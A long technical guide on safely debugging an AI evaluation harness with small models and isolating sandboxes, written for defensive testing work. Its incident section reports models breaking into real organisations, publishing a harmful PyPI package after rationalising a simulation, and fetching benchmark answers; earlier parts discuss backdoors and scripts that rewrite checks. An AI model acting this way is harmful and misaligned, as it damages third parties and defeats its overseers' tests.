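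Even the parameter count in a model's name can be ambiguous, because some models use only part of their weights for each token, and people may quote either the total or the active count. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Epoch AI gives it a score of 144.9 (plausible range 141.0 to 151.4) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126.0, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scores 144.7. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen model's weights would take up about 70 gigabytes, so anyone who checked the file size would see that it isn't small in the ordinary sense.

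Some small models also do well on individual security tasks. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models in one test, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters, recognised a serious flaw that Anthropic's Mythos had found. AISLE sells AI security services, and it gave the models only the relevant code. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program and using it in an attack. But if a team defines harmful ability as a single skill, it may find that a small model already has it.

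The best open models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking, since Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months. But on security tasks, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Using its own security index and the newer GLM-5.3, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security tasks than the strongest closed American models.

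If open models stay a fixed time behind closed ones, they improve just as fast, so old limits become unsafe. The best open models are too large to run on a laptop, but smaller models catch up with them later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it thought the lag in real use might be somewhat longer.

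A model file from 2024 is no more capable in 2026, unless a better harness gets more out of it. The danger is that someone will replace it with a newer model of the same size and assume that the old approval still applies, so approvals should name an exact file.

### A decision for the 3-billion-parameter model

The team could write its decision on one page. The numbers below are examples and not an established standard.

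| Part of the decision | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Use allowed | Attempt tasks written by the team, through the harness, to find faults in the harness and scorer |
| Use not allowed | Read web pages or outsiders' code; use real accounts or keys; write code that the team will keep |
| Evidence of origin | Repository linked from the developer's website; matching hash; valid signature if the publisher provides one; safetensors files and no custom loading code |
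| Evidence of ability | No complete success in 300 attempts at harmless imitations of an attack |
| Evidence from its record | No unrequested actions in 300 runs in the test environment, after a person has read the logs |
| Expiry | 90 days after the tests |
| Grounds for revoking it | A changed file, a credible report of a backdoor or stolen publisher account, an unrequested action, or a new use |

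The 300 attempts could be ten tries at each of 30 tasks. Some should be short, such as finding a fake key, and others should require the whole sequence from finding the key to using it. The small model may well pass some of the short tasks. If it completes even one whole sequence, the team should choose a weaker model or keep this one in the test environment. An older model may suit the job better than the latest one, if it comes in a safe file format.

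The team should run these tests in a good existing harness, because its own still has many faults. A failure is then stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 300 attempts suggests a success rate below 1 per cent on tasks like these. The same limit applies to unrequested actions if none occur in the 300 observed runs, so an approved model could still take as many as 20 in the 2,000 debugging runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can reach, because a wrong judgement could do much more harm on a laptop full of passwords.

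Limits on use reduce some of the risks that the evidence can't rule out. No test in the table would reliably find a backdoor, but a backdoor activates only when the model encounters its trigger. If the five people write every task, an outsider has little chance to show the model that trigger. An ordinary word or a date could still activate the backdoor by accident, which is a good reason to also deny the model access to real keys.

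The ninety-day approval period is a compromise. The model's weights stay the same, which favors a longer period, but people may discover flaws in the loading software, publish harnesses that make the model more capable, or report a problem involving its publisher. The team can renew the approval by checking for such news, reading a sample of recent logs, and repeating the ability tests in the best harness available at the time.

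Most revocations will probably have routine causes. A developer might want the model to repair code from a public library, which would expose it to text written by strangers. Or the publisher might replace the model's files with an improved version under the same name, so the hash would no longer match. The existing approval covers neither change, so the team has to make a new decision. If the model contacts an address that no task mentioned, the team should stop all runs, review the logs since the approval, replace any keys the laptop held, and treat the model as unknown again.

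## Building and debugging with the small model

Many faults in a harness have nothing to do with the model, so even after approving its 3-billion-parameter model, the team of five starts with replies written by the developers. It then loads a tiny model with random weights, and only after that starts the 2,000 debugging runs with the approved model.

People who write AI tests already develop with small models, though mainly to save time and money. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends a fast and cheap model during development and suggests OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. A team that cares about trust has reason to prefer an open model with a recorded hash, because it can't change unnoticed and needs no access key on the laptops.

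The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free framework for evaluating models, in May 2024. Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for the framework. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect's users include METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate advanced models.

To build a test in Inspect, a developer supplies a set of tasks, a solver (the procedure for prompting the model and carrying out its tool calls) and a scorer. The developer chooses the model separately, and in the examples in AISI's *Inspect*, names it when starting the test. For example, `inspect eval prices.py --model mockllm/model` uses scripted replies, and a different name after `--model` runs the same test on a different model. A settings file can also set the model, through a variable that Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* gives as `INSPECT_EVAL_MODEL`.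 Being able to switch models this way makes it easy to start the large model on a laptop by accident. The command fails if the laptop has neither the large model's weights nor an access key for it.

### Scripted replies

`mockllm/model` is a stand-in that returns replies the developers wrote in advance and contains no neural network, so a test gives the same result every time and doesn't need a network connection.

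For the task of repairing the program that adds up prices, the team might write three scripts:

- The replies run the checks, correct the faulty line and announce that the work is finished. The scorer should give full marks.
- The only reply announces that the work is finished. The scorer should give zero.
- The replies leave the program alone and rewrite the checks so that they always pass. The scorer should again give zero, but it will give full marks if it runs whatever checks it finds in the working folder.

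If the cheating script gets full marks, the team can make the scorer use a clean copy of the checks, which closes the loophole before any model has a chance to find it. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* calls the honest script a gold solver and advises giving it a name that nobody could mistake for a real entry in the results.

Other tools have stand-ins that find different faults. The one in Genkit's *Function mockModel*, part of a library for building AI applications, also records every request it receives. The team could use this record to discover that its harness isn't sending back the output of commands, which would otherwise look like a mistake by the model. Pydantic's Python library for building agents has a test model that calls every available tool and then answers. This quickly finds tools that crash, though Pydantic warns that the test model's usefulness "will vary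 significantly." The security scanner described in 0din's *Mock LLM* comes with a test server that can reply safely to every attack, so if the scanner then reports that an attack succeeded, the scanner has a fault.

For quick tests, Inspect Evals recommends faking the sandbox's output as well, instead of starting real containers. (A container is a packaged set of programs and files that the harness can start afresh for each run.) The team won't discover a fault in the container itself, such as a missing program, until it runs a slower test with a real one. A larger weakness of scripted tests is that they include only the replies somebody thought of.

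### A tiny model with random weights

A team that hosts its own models needs to check that its software can load a model, start a server and answer requests from the harness. The model used for this check doesn't have to be useful. In Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, developers who add a new model design to the Transformers library first test it at a very small size with random weights, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor. These tests check whether the model loads, saves and produces output of the right shape.

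One such model, Hugging Face's *tiny-random/inkling*, is a 7.3-megabyte imitation of Inkling, a large model from the company Thinking Machines. It has two layers, each only eight numbers wide, but it keeps Inkling's full vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens, which takes up most of the file. Its creator changed only the settings that determine size, so software loads it in much the same way as the original.

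The small model's output is gibberish, which makes it a fair test of the harness. The harness should record that the reply contained no valid tool call and carry on. If it crashes or tries to run part of the gibberish as a command, it needs to be fixed.

A tiny model is less useful for checking memory. It can reveal a leak, because memory use that keeps rising over 500 tiny runs points to a harness that never releases memory it has finished using. But the team has to calculate whether the large model will fit. Eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, and the large model's weights take up 800. Even if the weights fit, the server needs more memory for the text of each conversation, and long agent runs produce a lot of text.

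Tests with random weights can't detect numerical faults either. For those faults, Hugging Face runs separate tests with real weights and compares the output with expected values. It records these values for particular types of hardware because results differ slightly between generations of graphics processor.

Random weights are untrained, so they can't contain a backdoor, but the files around them can still be dangerous. The loading example for Hugging Face's *tiny-random/phi-moe* turns on `trust_remote_code`, which lets the repository's Python files run. A tiny copy of the team's large model would have the same problem, because it would need that model's settings file and perhaps its code. The team should build and load this copy in the test environment, and use a tiny copy of the small model on the laptops.

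### The full loop with the small model

The small model is the first participant that can respond to what happens. It reads a task, runs a command, sees an error and tries something else, usually in an order no developer would have written down. Two runs may turn out to share a folder and overwrite each other's files. A task description may specify one file name while the scorer looks for another. The model may also start a program that waits for a key press, which hangs the run.

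Inspect has several limits that deal with the last problem. The examples in AISI's *Setting Limits* include 15 minutes for a run, 3 minutes for a single command, 30 messages, 500,000 tokens and a cost of $2. The harness enforces these limits from outside the model. The US Department of Energy also recommends this in its guidance, which says to stop at the limit instead of asking the model whether it should continue.

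When a run hits a limit, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the model has produced, nearly always as incorrect, instead of recording an error. A run that timed out because of a slow container therefore looks the same in the results table as one in which the model failed, and somebody has to open the log to tell them apart.

If the test has 60 tasks, the team could divide its 2,000 runs into three stages. The first 200 runs would repeat ten tasks 20 times each while the developers fix the most obvious faults. The next 1,500 would cover all 60 tasks 25 times each. The last 300 would be a rehearsal with five attempts at each task, the same number the large model will get later. Whenever the small model exposes a fault, a developer writes a script that reproduces it, so that the team will notice if a later change brings the fault back.

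The team can tolerate some errors early on. AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that a developer can set Inspect to stop a test only when more than, say, 10 per cent of the runs have errors, and then allow none in the final version. The rehearsal should use the strict setting. If 300 runs finish without an error, the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs would have one, at least with this model.

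### What the team freezes

A rehearsal with the small model is good evidence only if the large model later runs on the same setup. The team therefore freezes everything that could affect a score, except the model, before the last 300 debugging runs.

| What the team freezes | How it identifies the frozen version | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The harness and scorer | The identifier that its version-control system gives each saved state of the code | A late "small fix" changes how the scorer rounds or compares answers |
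| The container image | A hash of the image, with a fixed version of every program inside | A rebuilt image contains a newer Python, and some tasks stop working |
| The task set | The exact revision of the data, not a label such as "latest" | Somebody corrects a task online, and two models get different questions |
| Prompts, limits and tool list | A settings file saved with the code | The large model gets more time or a clearer instruction than the rehearsal tested |
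| Inspect itself | Its version number | An update changes what happens when a run reaches a limit |

The first four rows should cause little argument. Black, Arbeid and colleagues' *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, written by AISI staff, recommends but doesn't require fixed versions of any added software and of everything inside a container. It also suggests replacing live websites with static copies where possible.

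Freezing Inspect is harder. According to AISI's *Changelog* (2026), version 0.3.287 changed some agents' limits so that reaching one ends the agent instead of the whole run. A team halfway through its test would want to avoid that update. But the same version also fixed a fault that made Claude models Inspect didn't recognise fail when an agent's tools changed, and a team with a brand-new Claude model would need that fix. If the large model requires an update, the team should install it on the laptops first and repeat the 300-run rehearsal.

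Before the large model runs at all, the honest script should get full marks on all 60 tasks, and the idle and cheating scripts should get zero. The rehearsal should have finished without an error in the harness, and the test environment should have passed its own isolation checks. Someone should also be able to stop the model without its cooperation. The Department of Energy suggests doing this by killing the process, revoking the model's credential or disabling its account.

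### Where the small model misleads

The obvious objection is that the team has used 2,000 runs to learn how its harness behaves with the wrong model. The software engineer Tian Pan makes this case about commercial software in *You Test on the Cheap Model and Ship on the Expensive One*. Pan argues that a model is more like the environment a program runs in than one of its parts, so if a developer swaps the model, every earlier test result describes a system nobody is running any more.

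Pan mainly criticizes companies that decide whether to release a change by looking at a cheap model's scores. That part of the criticism doesn't apply to the team, which discards the small model's scores and uses the runs to check its code. Some of that code behaves the same whichever model is connected. A container that builds correctly for one model will build correctly for another, and a scorer gives the same mark to the same file.

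The objection is much stronger for code that handles the model's replies. Pan says that small models often fail to recognise that they need a tool, while the most advanced models take instructions more literally and refuse more often. He cites no studies for these claims, but the long list of special cases in AISI's *Model Providers* supports the general point. For models with no built-in way to make tool calls, Inspect can describe the tools in the prompt and ask for calls inside special tags. If the team turned this on for the small model, its 2,000 runs would never execute the code that handles the large model's calls.

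Some recent Claude models can return several actions in one reply when they operate a computer's screen and mouse. Inspect runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A harness tested only with one call per reply might run the first and ignore the rest. Gemini models sometimes produce malformed calls, and Inspect requests a corrected version up to three times. For Gemini models that it reached through a proxy, AISI also tried adding a hint to the prompt about how to call functions. In live trials, the hint made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool calls in a loop and didn't reduce the number of malformed calls. A developer could easily have added such a hint for the small model and assumed it wouldn't harm a better one.

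Reaching an unreleased model through that proxy under a codename can stop a run from starting, because Inspect may not be able to find out how much text the model accepts. Setting a cost limit also causes an error until the team supplies prices for the model.

Limits that suit the small model can spoil the large model's results without any error message. For example, a limit of 30 messages allows only 14 commands, because the conversation opens with two messages and each command and its output add two more. That is enough for a small model that usually gives up after five commands, but the large model might still be making good progress when it reaches the limit, and Inspect would mark the attempt wrong. Inspect Evals therefore recommends having a capable model attempt the task to see how many turns, tokens and seconds it needs.

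Time limits can cause a similar problem, because requests to a small model on a laptop never wait in a queue, while requests to a busy provider can wait for minutes. Inspect has a separate working limit that excludes most waiting time, and AISI advises using it together with an ordinary time limit.

Late steps are a problem because the small model rarely reaches them. Suppose a run ends at the model's first mistake. If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, about 30 of the 2,000 runs will get through 40 steps. At 80 per cent, probably none will. The team can partly make up for this with scripts, since a scripted run reaches step 40 every time. It can also divide long tasks into shorter ones, as Black and colleagues suggest, so that the small model starts some runs near the end.

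Scripts help less with loopholes in the scoring. The team can script the ways of cheating it thinks of, but a more capable model may find others. A rehearsal in which the small model doesn't cheat is very weak evidence that there are no loopholes, because a model that can't solve the task honestly usually can't find a clever way around it either.

Mismatch can also come from differences other than size. In *Herding CATs*, models of equal size had very different scores. Debugging with a second small model from another developer is an easy way to find out whether the harness depends on behavior specific to one model, provided the second model goes through its own approval.

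A related question in safety research is whether results from small models hold for large ones. Sometimes they do. Souly and colleagues found this for the poisoning attacks they studied, but only by training the larger models as well, so their result wouldn't justify skipping the test on the large model.

### Short runs of the large model

The team can deal with much of the mismatch by giving the large model a few trial runs in the test environment before the 300 that count, and making any repairs on the laptops. Black and colleagues require something close to these trial runs. Anyone who submits a test to AISI must run it on a leading model and read the logs for faults in the tools or the connection to the model. They must also show that a leading model or a person can complete at least one example, or at least one in each category if the test has several. The standard does not specify where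 developers should make repairs, so making them on separate machines is an addition for security.

The first round might be ten runs. Eight can be short, because the large model's tool call format will usually be clear within a few minutes. The other two should have generous limits, or the team will learn nothing about late steps. A person then reads all ten logs, including those of the successful runs, because a surprisingly good score may mean the model found a loophole. It helps if the log includes the exact text the model sent, and AISI's *Extensions* describes how the code that connects Inspect to a model can store it there.

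Suppose the log shows that the large model sent two commands in one reply and the harness ran only the first. Fixing this on the test machine would mean running half-repaired code with the unknown model, which the arrangement exists to prevent, even though the fix would probably take only ten minutes. The engineer would also soon want source code and passwords on that machine.

The engineer describes the fault in one sentence. On a laptop, a developer writes a scripted reply with two harmless commands, confirms that the harness ignores the second, and repairs the harness. None of this requires the large model or its original text, which is better left in the test environment because it may contain planted instructions. The developer then runs all the scripts and a fresh rehearsal with the small model, freezes the new version, and sends it for another round of trials.

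This is slower than repairing the harness immediately, and a fault that nobody can reproduce with a script may take several rounds. But the extra exposure to the large model is small. Three rounds of ten runs would bring the large model's total to 330, and the small model would still account for about 86 per cent of all runs.

Trial runs are good at finding common faults. Ten runs have a 97 per cent chance of showing a fault that affects three runs in ten, and a 65 per cent chance of showing one that affects one in ten. They will probably miss a fault that affects one run in a hundred, and even 30 runs would have only a 26 per cent chance of catching it. Such faults tend to appear during the 300 scored runs, so the team has to keep reading logs after the trials end. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* calls for a separate analysis of each model's logs, and allows a random sample of 100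 when there are more than 100 logs.

The team should decide in advance what to do if it finds a fault at run 180. The rule of thumb at Inspect Evals is to give a test a new version number whenever a change could affect its results. Under that rule, the first 180 scores belong to the old version, and combining them with 120 from the repaired version would produce a result that is not valid for either. If the fault could have affected any task, the team restarts all 300 runs. If it affected only one task, the team can repeat all five attempts at that task and keep the other results. The trial runs never count towards the score, because the team changed the harness in response to them.

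## Isolating the test environment and checking that it is isolated

The large model issues its first commands in the trial runs, so the test environment has to contain it from then on. Containment can fail because a capable model defeats a limit, or because somebody left the limit off or set it too loosely. Most of the failures that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 did not involve a model defeating a limit, so the team has to check that the environment is isolated as well as build it that way.

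### Tools, host and network

AISI has published a set of sandboxes for Inspect, together with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- tooling, which covers the tools the model has and whether it can run code;
- host, which covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to, or damaging, the machine that runs it;
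- network, which covers what the model can contact, including the internet.

A team can be strict about one of tooling, host and network while being relaxed about another. The model might have no tools, a few narrow ones (such as one that reads a single file), or a shell, which runs any command. The host can be anything from an ordinary container to a separate computer. The sandbox might be able to reach the whole internet, a short list of approved addresses, only the other machines in the test, or nothing.

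A strict limit on host access, network access or tools doesn't make up for a loose limit on another. Even in a well-sealed virtual machine that keeps it from reading the host's files, a model with internet access can attack a stranger's website. Removing the network prevents that attack, but a model in a container might still find a flaw in the host. Limiting tools does little for the team of five because its tasks require a shell, which a model can use to write most of the tools the team might withhold. The team therefore has to rely on the host and network limits.

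The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) playbook gives the general rule of matching containment to the risk of the work, and AISI expects senior staff and technical leads to choose the settings case by case. METR, the evaluation organisation, has reduced the choice to two levels in Hawk, its system for running Inspect tests on a cluster of machines. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, the sandbox at the "standard" level is usually an ordinary container, and each task decides its own network access. At the "strict" level, containers run without special privileges, with a stronger barrier between them and the host, and can reach only what the person launching the test has allowed.

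At the strict level, the author of a task can't enable internet access for everyone who later runs it. Hawk also won't start a strict test unless it can apply all the controls. This is a good rule for any harness, because people tend to notice when a test won't start, but a test that runs with weaker limits looks normal.

### Keeping the harness outside the sandbox

Inspect runs outside the sandbox, sends each of the model's commands into it and collects the output. The model and the sandbox have no direct connection to each other.

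Because the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs neither a network connection nor a key for the model. If the harness ran inside, the model's commands could read the key, rewrite the scorer or edit the log. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the same setup in Hawk, where a trusted program outside the sandbox makes every request to the model. The sandbox has neither the key nor the address for those requests.

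The harness still receives the output of each command, and the model can influence that output. AISI expects that models may one day use it to attack Inspect's own code, and is considering defences. In the meantime, a harness should treat everything from the sandbox as plain text and never run any of it.

A more ordinary mistake is to assume that everything in a test runs inside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* says that the code for tools, agents and scorers runs with the harness, and that only work explicitly sent to the sandbox runs there. For example, a tool that downloads a library's documentation runs on the harness machine, with that machine's permissions and internet access, even if the sandbox's network is cut off. Inspect's web search tool also runs outside the sandbox.

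Some model providers offer tools that run on the providers' own servers, such as web search and code execution. METR advises treating any of these tools as network access, since the sandbox's rules don't apply to them. Inspect has a `local` sandbox type, which runs commands directly on the harness machine. AISI lists it as "no sandbox", and Hawk blocks it at both levels because the model's commands could access the harness's credentials.

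### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected computers

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program can read, change and contact. Containers share the host's kernel, which hides the rest of the machine from the programs inside. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that unknown code in a container puts that kernel at risk, and anyone who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. AISI found that advanced models could often escape containers with common configuration mistakes. AISI also advises against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain full privileges there.

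gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's requests itself, so an attack written for the real kernel hits the substitute instead. A virtual machine goes further and has a complete kernel of its own, on hardware that the host imitates. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a small virtual machine for this reason.

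Stronger isolation has drawbacks. METR reports that its most restricted virtual machines can't use graphics processors, their memory is fixed, and Hawk shuts them down after about 8 gigabytes of traffic. Hawk also records each program before letting it start. On half a processor, a loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 on a virtual machine where programs didn't have to wait. At those rates, a coding task that starts 2,000 short programs in a row would take almost a minute instead of about five seconds, which could push a run over its time limit.

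Inspect can work on a computer that is physically disconnected from any network if somebody has already copied the container images and helper programs onto it. The team would also have to host the large model on disconnected machines, because the computer couldn't reach a model provider. Copying the model's 800 gigabytes of weights onto a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second would take about 27 minutes. That delay is acceptable once, but somebody would also have to carry in every later repair to the harness.

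| Type | What separates it from the host | Main costs | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The shared kernel hides other programs and files | Very low | Scripts and the approved small model |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program | Some software behaves differently; no graphics processors in METR's system | An unknown model on ordinary coding tasks |
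| Virtual machine | Its own kernel on imitated hardware | Fixed memory, slower starts, more upkeep | An unknown model, especially in tests of hacking skills |
| Physically disconnected computer | No shared machine and no network | People carry every file in and out; no hosted models | Weights or tests too dangerous for any connected machine |

The first three types differ only in how they protect the host. Any of them can have full internet access, so a team that buys stronger virtual machines may feel safer without changing what the model can contact.

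### Keys, data, monitoring and clean-up

Even a strong sandbox can fail, so it helps to keep anything useful out of the model's reach. Credentials are the most important thing to remove. Cloud machines usually have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can get information about the machine and often its credentials. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers, has settings for agent sandboxes that block this address and stop the cluster from giving each sandbox a login token. A container on a rented server may have access to both the address and a token unless somebody turns them off.

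Some tasks need a credential, for example to download a private file. In Hawk, a proxy (a go-between for network requests) outside the sandbox can add the credential to approved requests, so the model can use the file without holding the credential. METR warns that a web page that repeats the request back would reveal the credential to the model, so a team has to name the exact pages to which the proxy may send it. Credentials should also expire soon after the test, so that a stolen one is much less useful even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

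A test environment can contain real data even if it has no customer records. AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Some of this came from domain names in network settings and security certificates. It would be enough for the team to give test machines generic names such as `box-3` and build the container image under an account that doesn't include anyone's name.

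Monitoring has to happen outside the sandbox, where the model can't edit the record. Hawk's proxy logs the requests it passes on and many of those it refuses, but METR says the log can lose records. Blocking doesn't depend on the log, so a lost record doesn't open a connection. For high-risk tests, METR also suggests that a person approve tool calls as they happen, though this would be too burdensome for all 300 runs.

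Inspect gives each run its own sandbox, so a file left behind in one run can't help or mislead the model in the next. This protects the results as well as the machines. A new sandbox doesn't clean the host or the harness machine, so a team that wants to be sure nothing has survived there has to rebuild them separately.

### Models wrongly told that they were offline

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

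All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into simulated machines. Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access, and according to Anthropic neither company knew. The consequences differed between the three incidents:

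- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure.
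- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The network boundary failed in all three incidents because it was open. The host boundary was not involved, so running the same tests in stronger virtual machines would not have prevented them. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

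The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave models that had been ordered to attack a reason to treat every system they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic points out that this was its latest model, but also that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

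Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In its later report on the same events, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it puts more of the blame on the models. According to that report, they were ready to keep going even when this could cause harm, and they habitually interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Both accounts can be true, and under either one, a team can't count on a model to notice that a boundary is missing and stop.

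#### Other companies' disclosures

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests. The models had been told they were offline. One broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI also reported a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

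Semafor reports that Meta's models also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests by Irregular, and that all three developers blamed a misconfiguration.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the name clash happened. In the scenario, a malicious employee of a medium-sized company uses a model to try to get into its production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether a real company or website already used it, but they missed a little-known domain. The model received the name along with the internal addresses of the simulated target. It nearly always stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs it targeted the real domain. Once, a model reached another site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

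Irregular traces the public disclosures to this single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. The open connection is the better explanation because it was present in every case. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the company did not give the total number of incidents and that security experts thought it had left key questions unanswered. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but outsiders can't convert that rate into a count without the number of simulations.

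In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its July review had missed, after scanning about 481 million transcripts and picking out 9.2 million for closer inspection. The Next Web reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, again in an environment built by the same partner.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had a different fault in its network boundary. ComplexDiscovery reports that the list of sites Moonshot's Kimi K3 model could reach was too permissive, and the model fetched a benchmark's answers from GitHub. The network limit worked as configured, but the list included a site that held the answers.

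#### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigating them, and stricter checks on outside suppliers. The Next Web reports that partners must now meet certain requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, credentials, monitoring, and stopping rules.

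According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. This removes the fault but may make some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what a model would help them do. The team of five does not face this tradeoff, because its models don't need the internet to repair a program that adds up prices.

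### Checks that would have caught the fault

The team could easily make the same mistake with Inspect. By default, Inspect writes a Docker settings file that switches off the container's network. If a developer supplies another settings file, perhaps to limit each container to half a gigabyte of memory, Inspect uses that file instead. Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default, so the container can now reach the internet. Adding the line `network_mode: none` to the new file fixes this, but the results would not show that the line was missing.

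Watching the model is a poor way to find such a fault. If an incident occurred in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the team would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing one in its 300 runs. Irregular also says that the incidents usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run, so reading the start of each log wouldn't help. But the open connection was presumably there from the start of every affected run, and anyone who tried to use it would have found it.

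#### Probing from inside

A probe is a harmless attempt to make a connection that should fail. The harness starts the sandbox, runs several probes from inside it, and lets the model begin only if every connection fails. *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from the software company Aident, recommends trying both a domain name and a fixed IP address, because one may work when the other doesn't. Even a blocked request can leak information if the sandbox can still look up domain names. The guide also covers private addresses and the metadata service.

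Aident's sample script tries to fetch a web page with a program called curl, and reports that the network is blocked if the attempt fails for any reason. In a container that doesn't have curl, it would report that the network is blocked even if it were open. This mistake is easy to copy, so a team should first run its own probe in a container with the network on, to confirm that the probe can detect a connection. The team can also direct the probe at its own small server and check that server's log, in case a request gets out but the reply doesn't get back.

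The scripted replies that the team used for debugging are especially useful for checking isolation. A script can call every tool the model will have and try to reach the team's server through each one. Its commands take the same route as the model's, so the test also catches a tool that fetches web pages through the harness machine, which a probe run only inside the sandbox would miss.

Probing would very likely have exposed the open connection in all of Irregular's reported cases. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped find the problem sooner. Probing wouldn't have helped Moonshot, because a probe of an ordinary website would have failed as expected while GitHub remained open. When a sandbox has a list of approved sites, somebody has to read the list and consider what a model could find or do on each one.

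METR relies more on checking the configuration than on probes. Hawk doesn't yet run an automatic probe before a test, so METR tells users to check by hand that the final network rules allow only what the test needs. Reading the rules can reveal an approved site that nobody thought to probe, and a probe can reveal that the machine isn't applying them. A team should do both, since they take little effort.

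#### A recorded configuration for every run

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A probe alone might not have exposed the misunderstanding. Some of Irregular's tests need internet access, so engineers at either company who found the connection open could have assumed that the other company wanted it. The engineers needed a written statement of what the network was supposed to allow, to compare with the probe's result. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

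The record should contain the settings the sandbox actually used, after the software has combined every file and default. In the memory-limit example, the developer's file has no network settings, so a reviewer might assume that Inspect's default still applies. The final settings would show a network with outgoing access.

Saving these settings and the probe's result with each run also makes later investigations much easier. Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and its July search missed the January case. With a record for every run, it could have started by listing, within minutes, all runs in which a probe had succeeded, though the list would have been only as reliable as the probes.

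#### Names that can't belong to anyone

Irregular recommends checking invented domain names again before each run, because people keep registering new ones. It is safer to use a name that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve the ending `.test` for this purpose, so `northgate-tools.test` will never be a real company's public address. The team has to set up its own lookup for the name inside the sandbox, which takes one line in a file.

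This doesn't remove the risk completely. A model that learns the target is called Northgate Tools could still guess `northgate-tools.com`, and the model that ended up on a similarly named site shows that even an unused name can lead a model to a real site. The domain ending may also make it obvious that the company is invented, which could change how a model behaves. An evaluator that needs realistic names can register the domains itself and leave them pointing to no server.

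Name checks might well have prevented Opus 4.7's four runs against the company with the matching domain, but they wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing on PyPI or the research model from scanning 9,000 targets. Only a closed network would have prevented all the incidents, though choosing safe names is still worth the small effort.

#### A true and specific prompt

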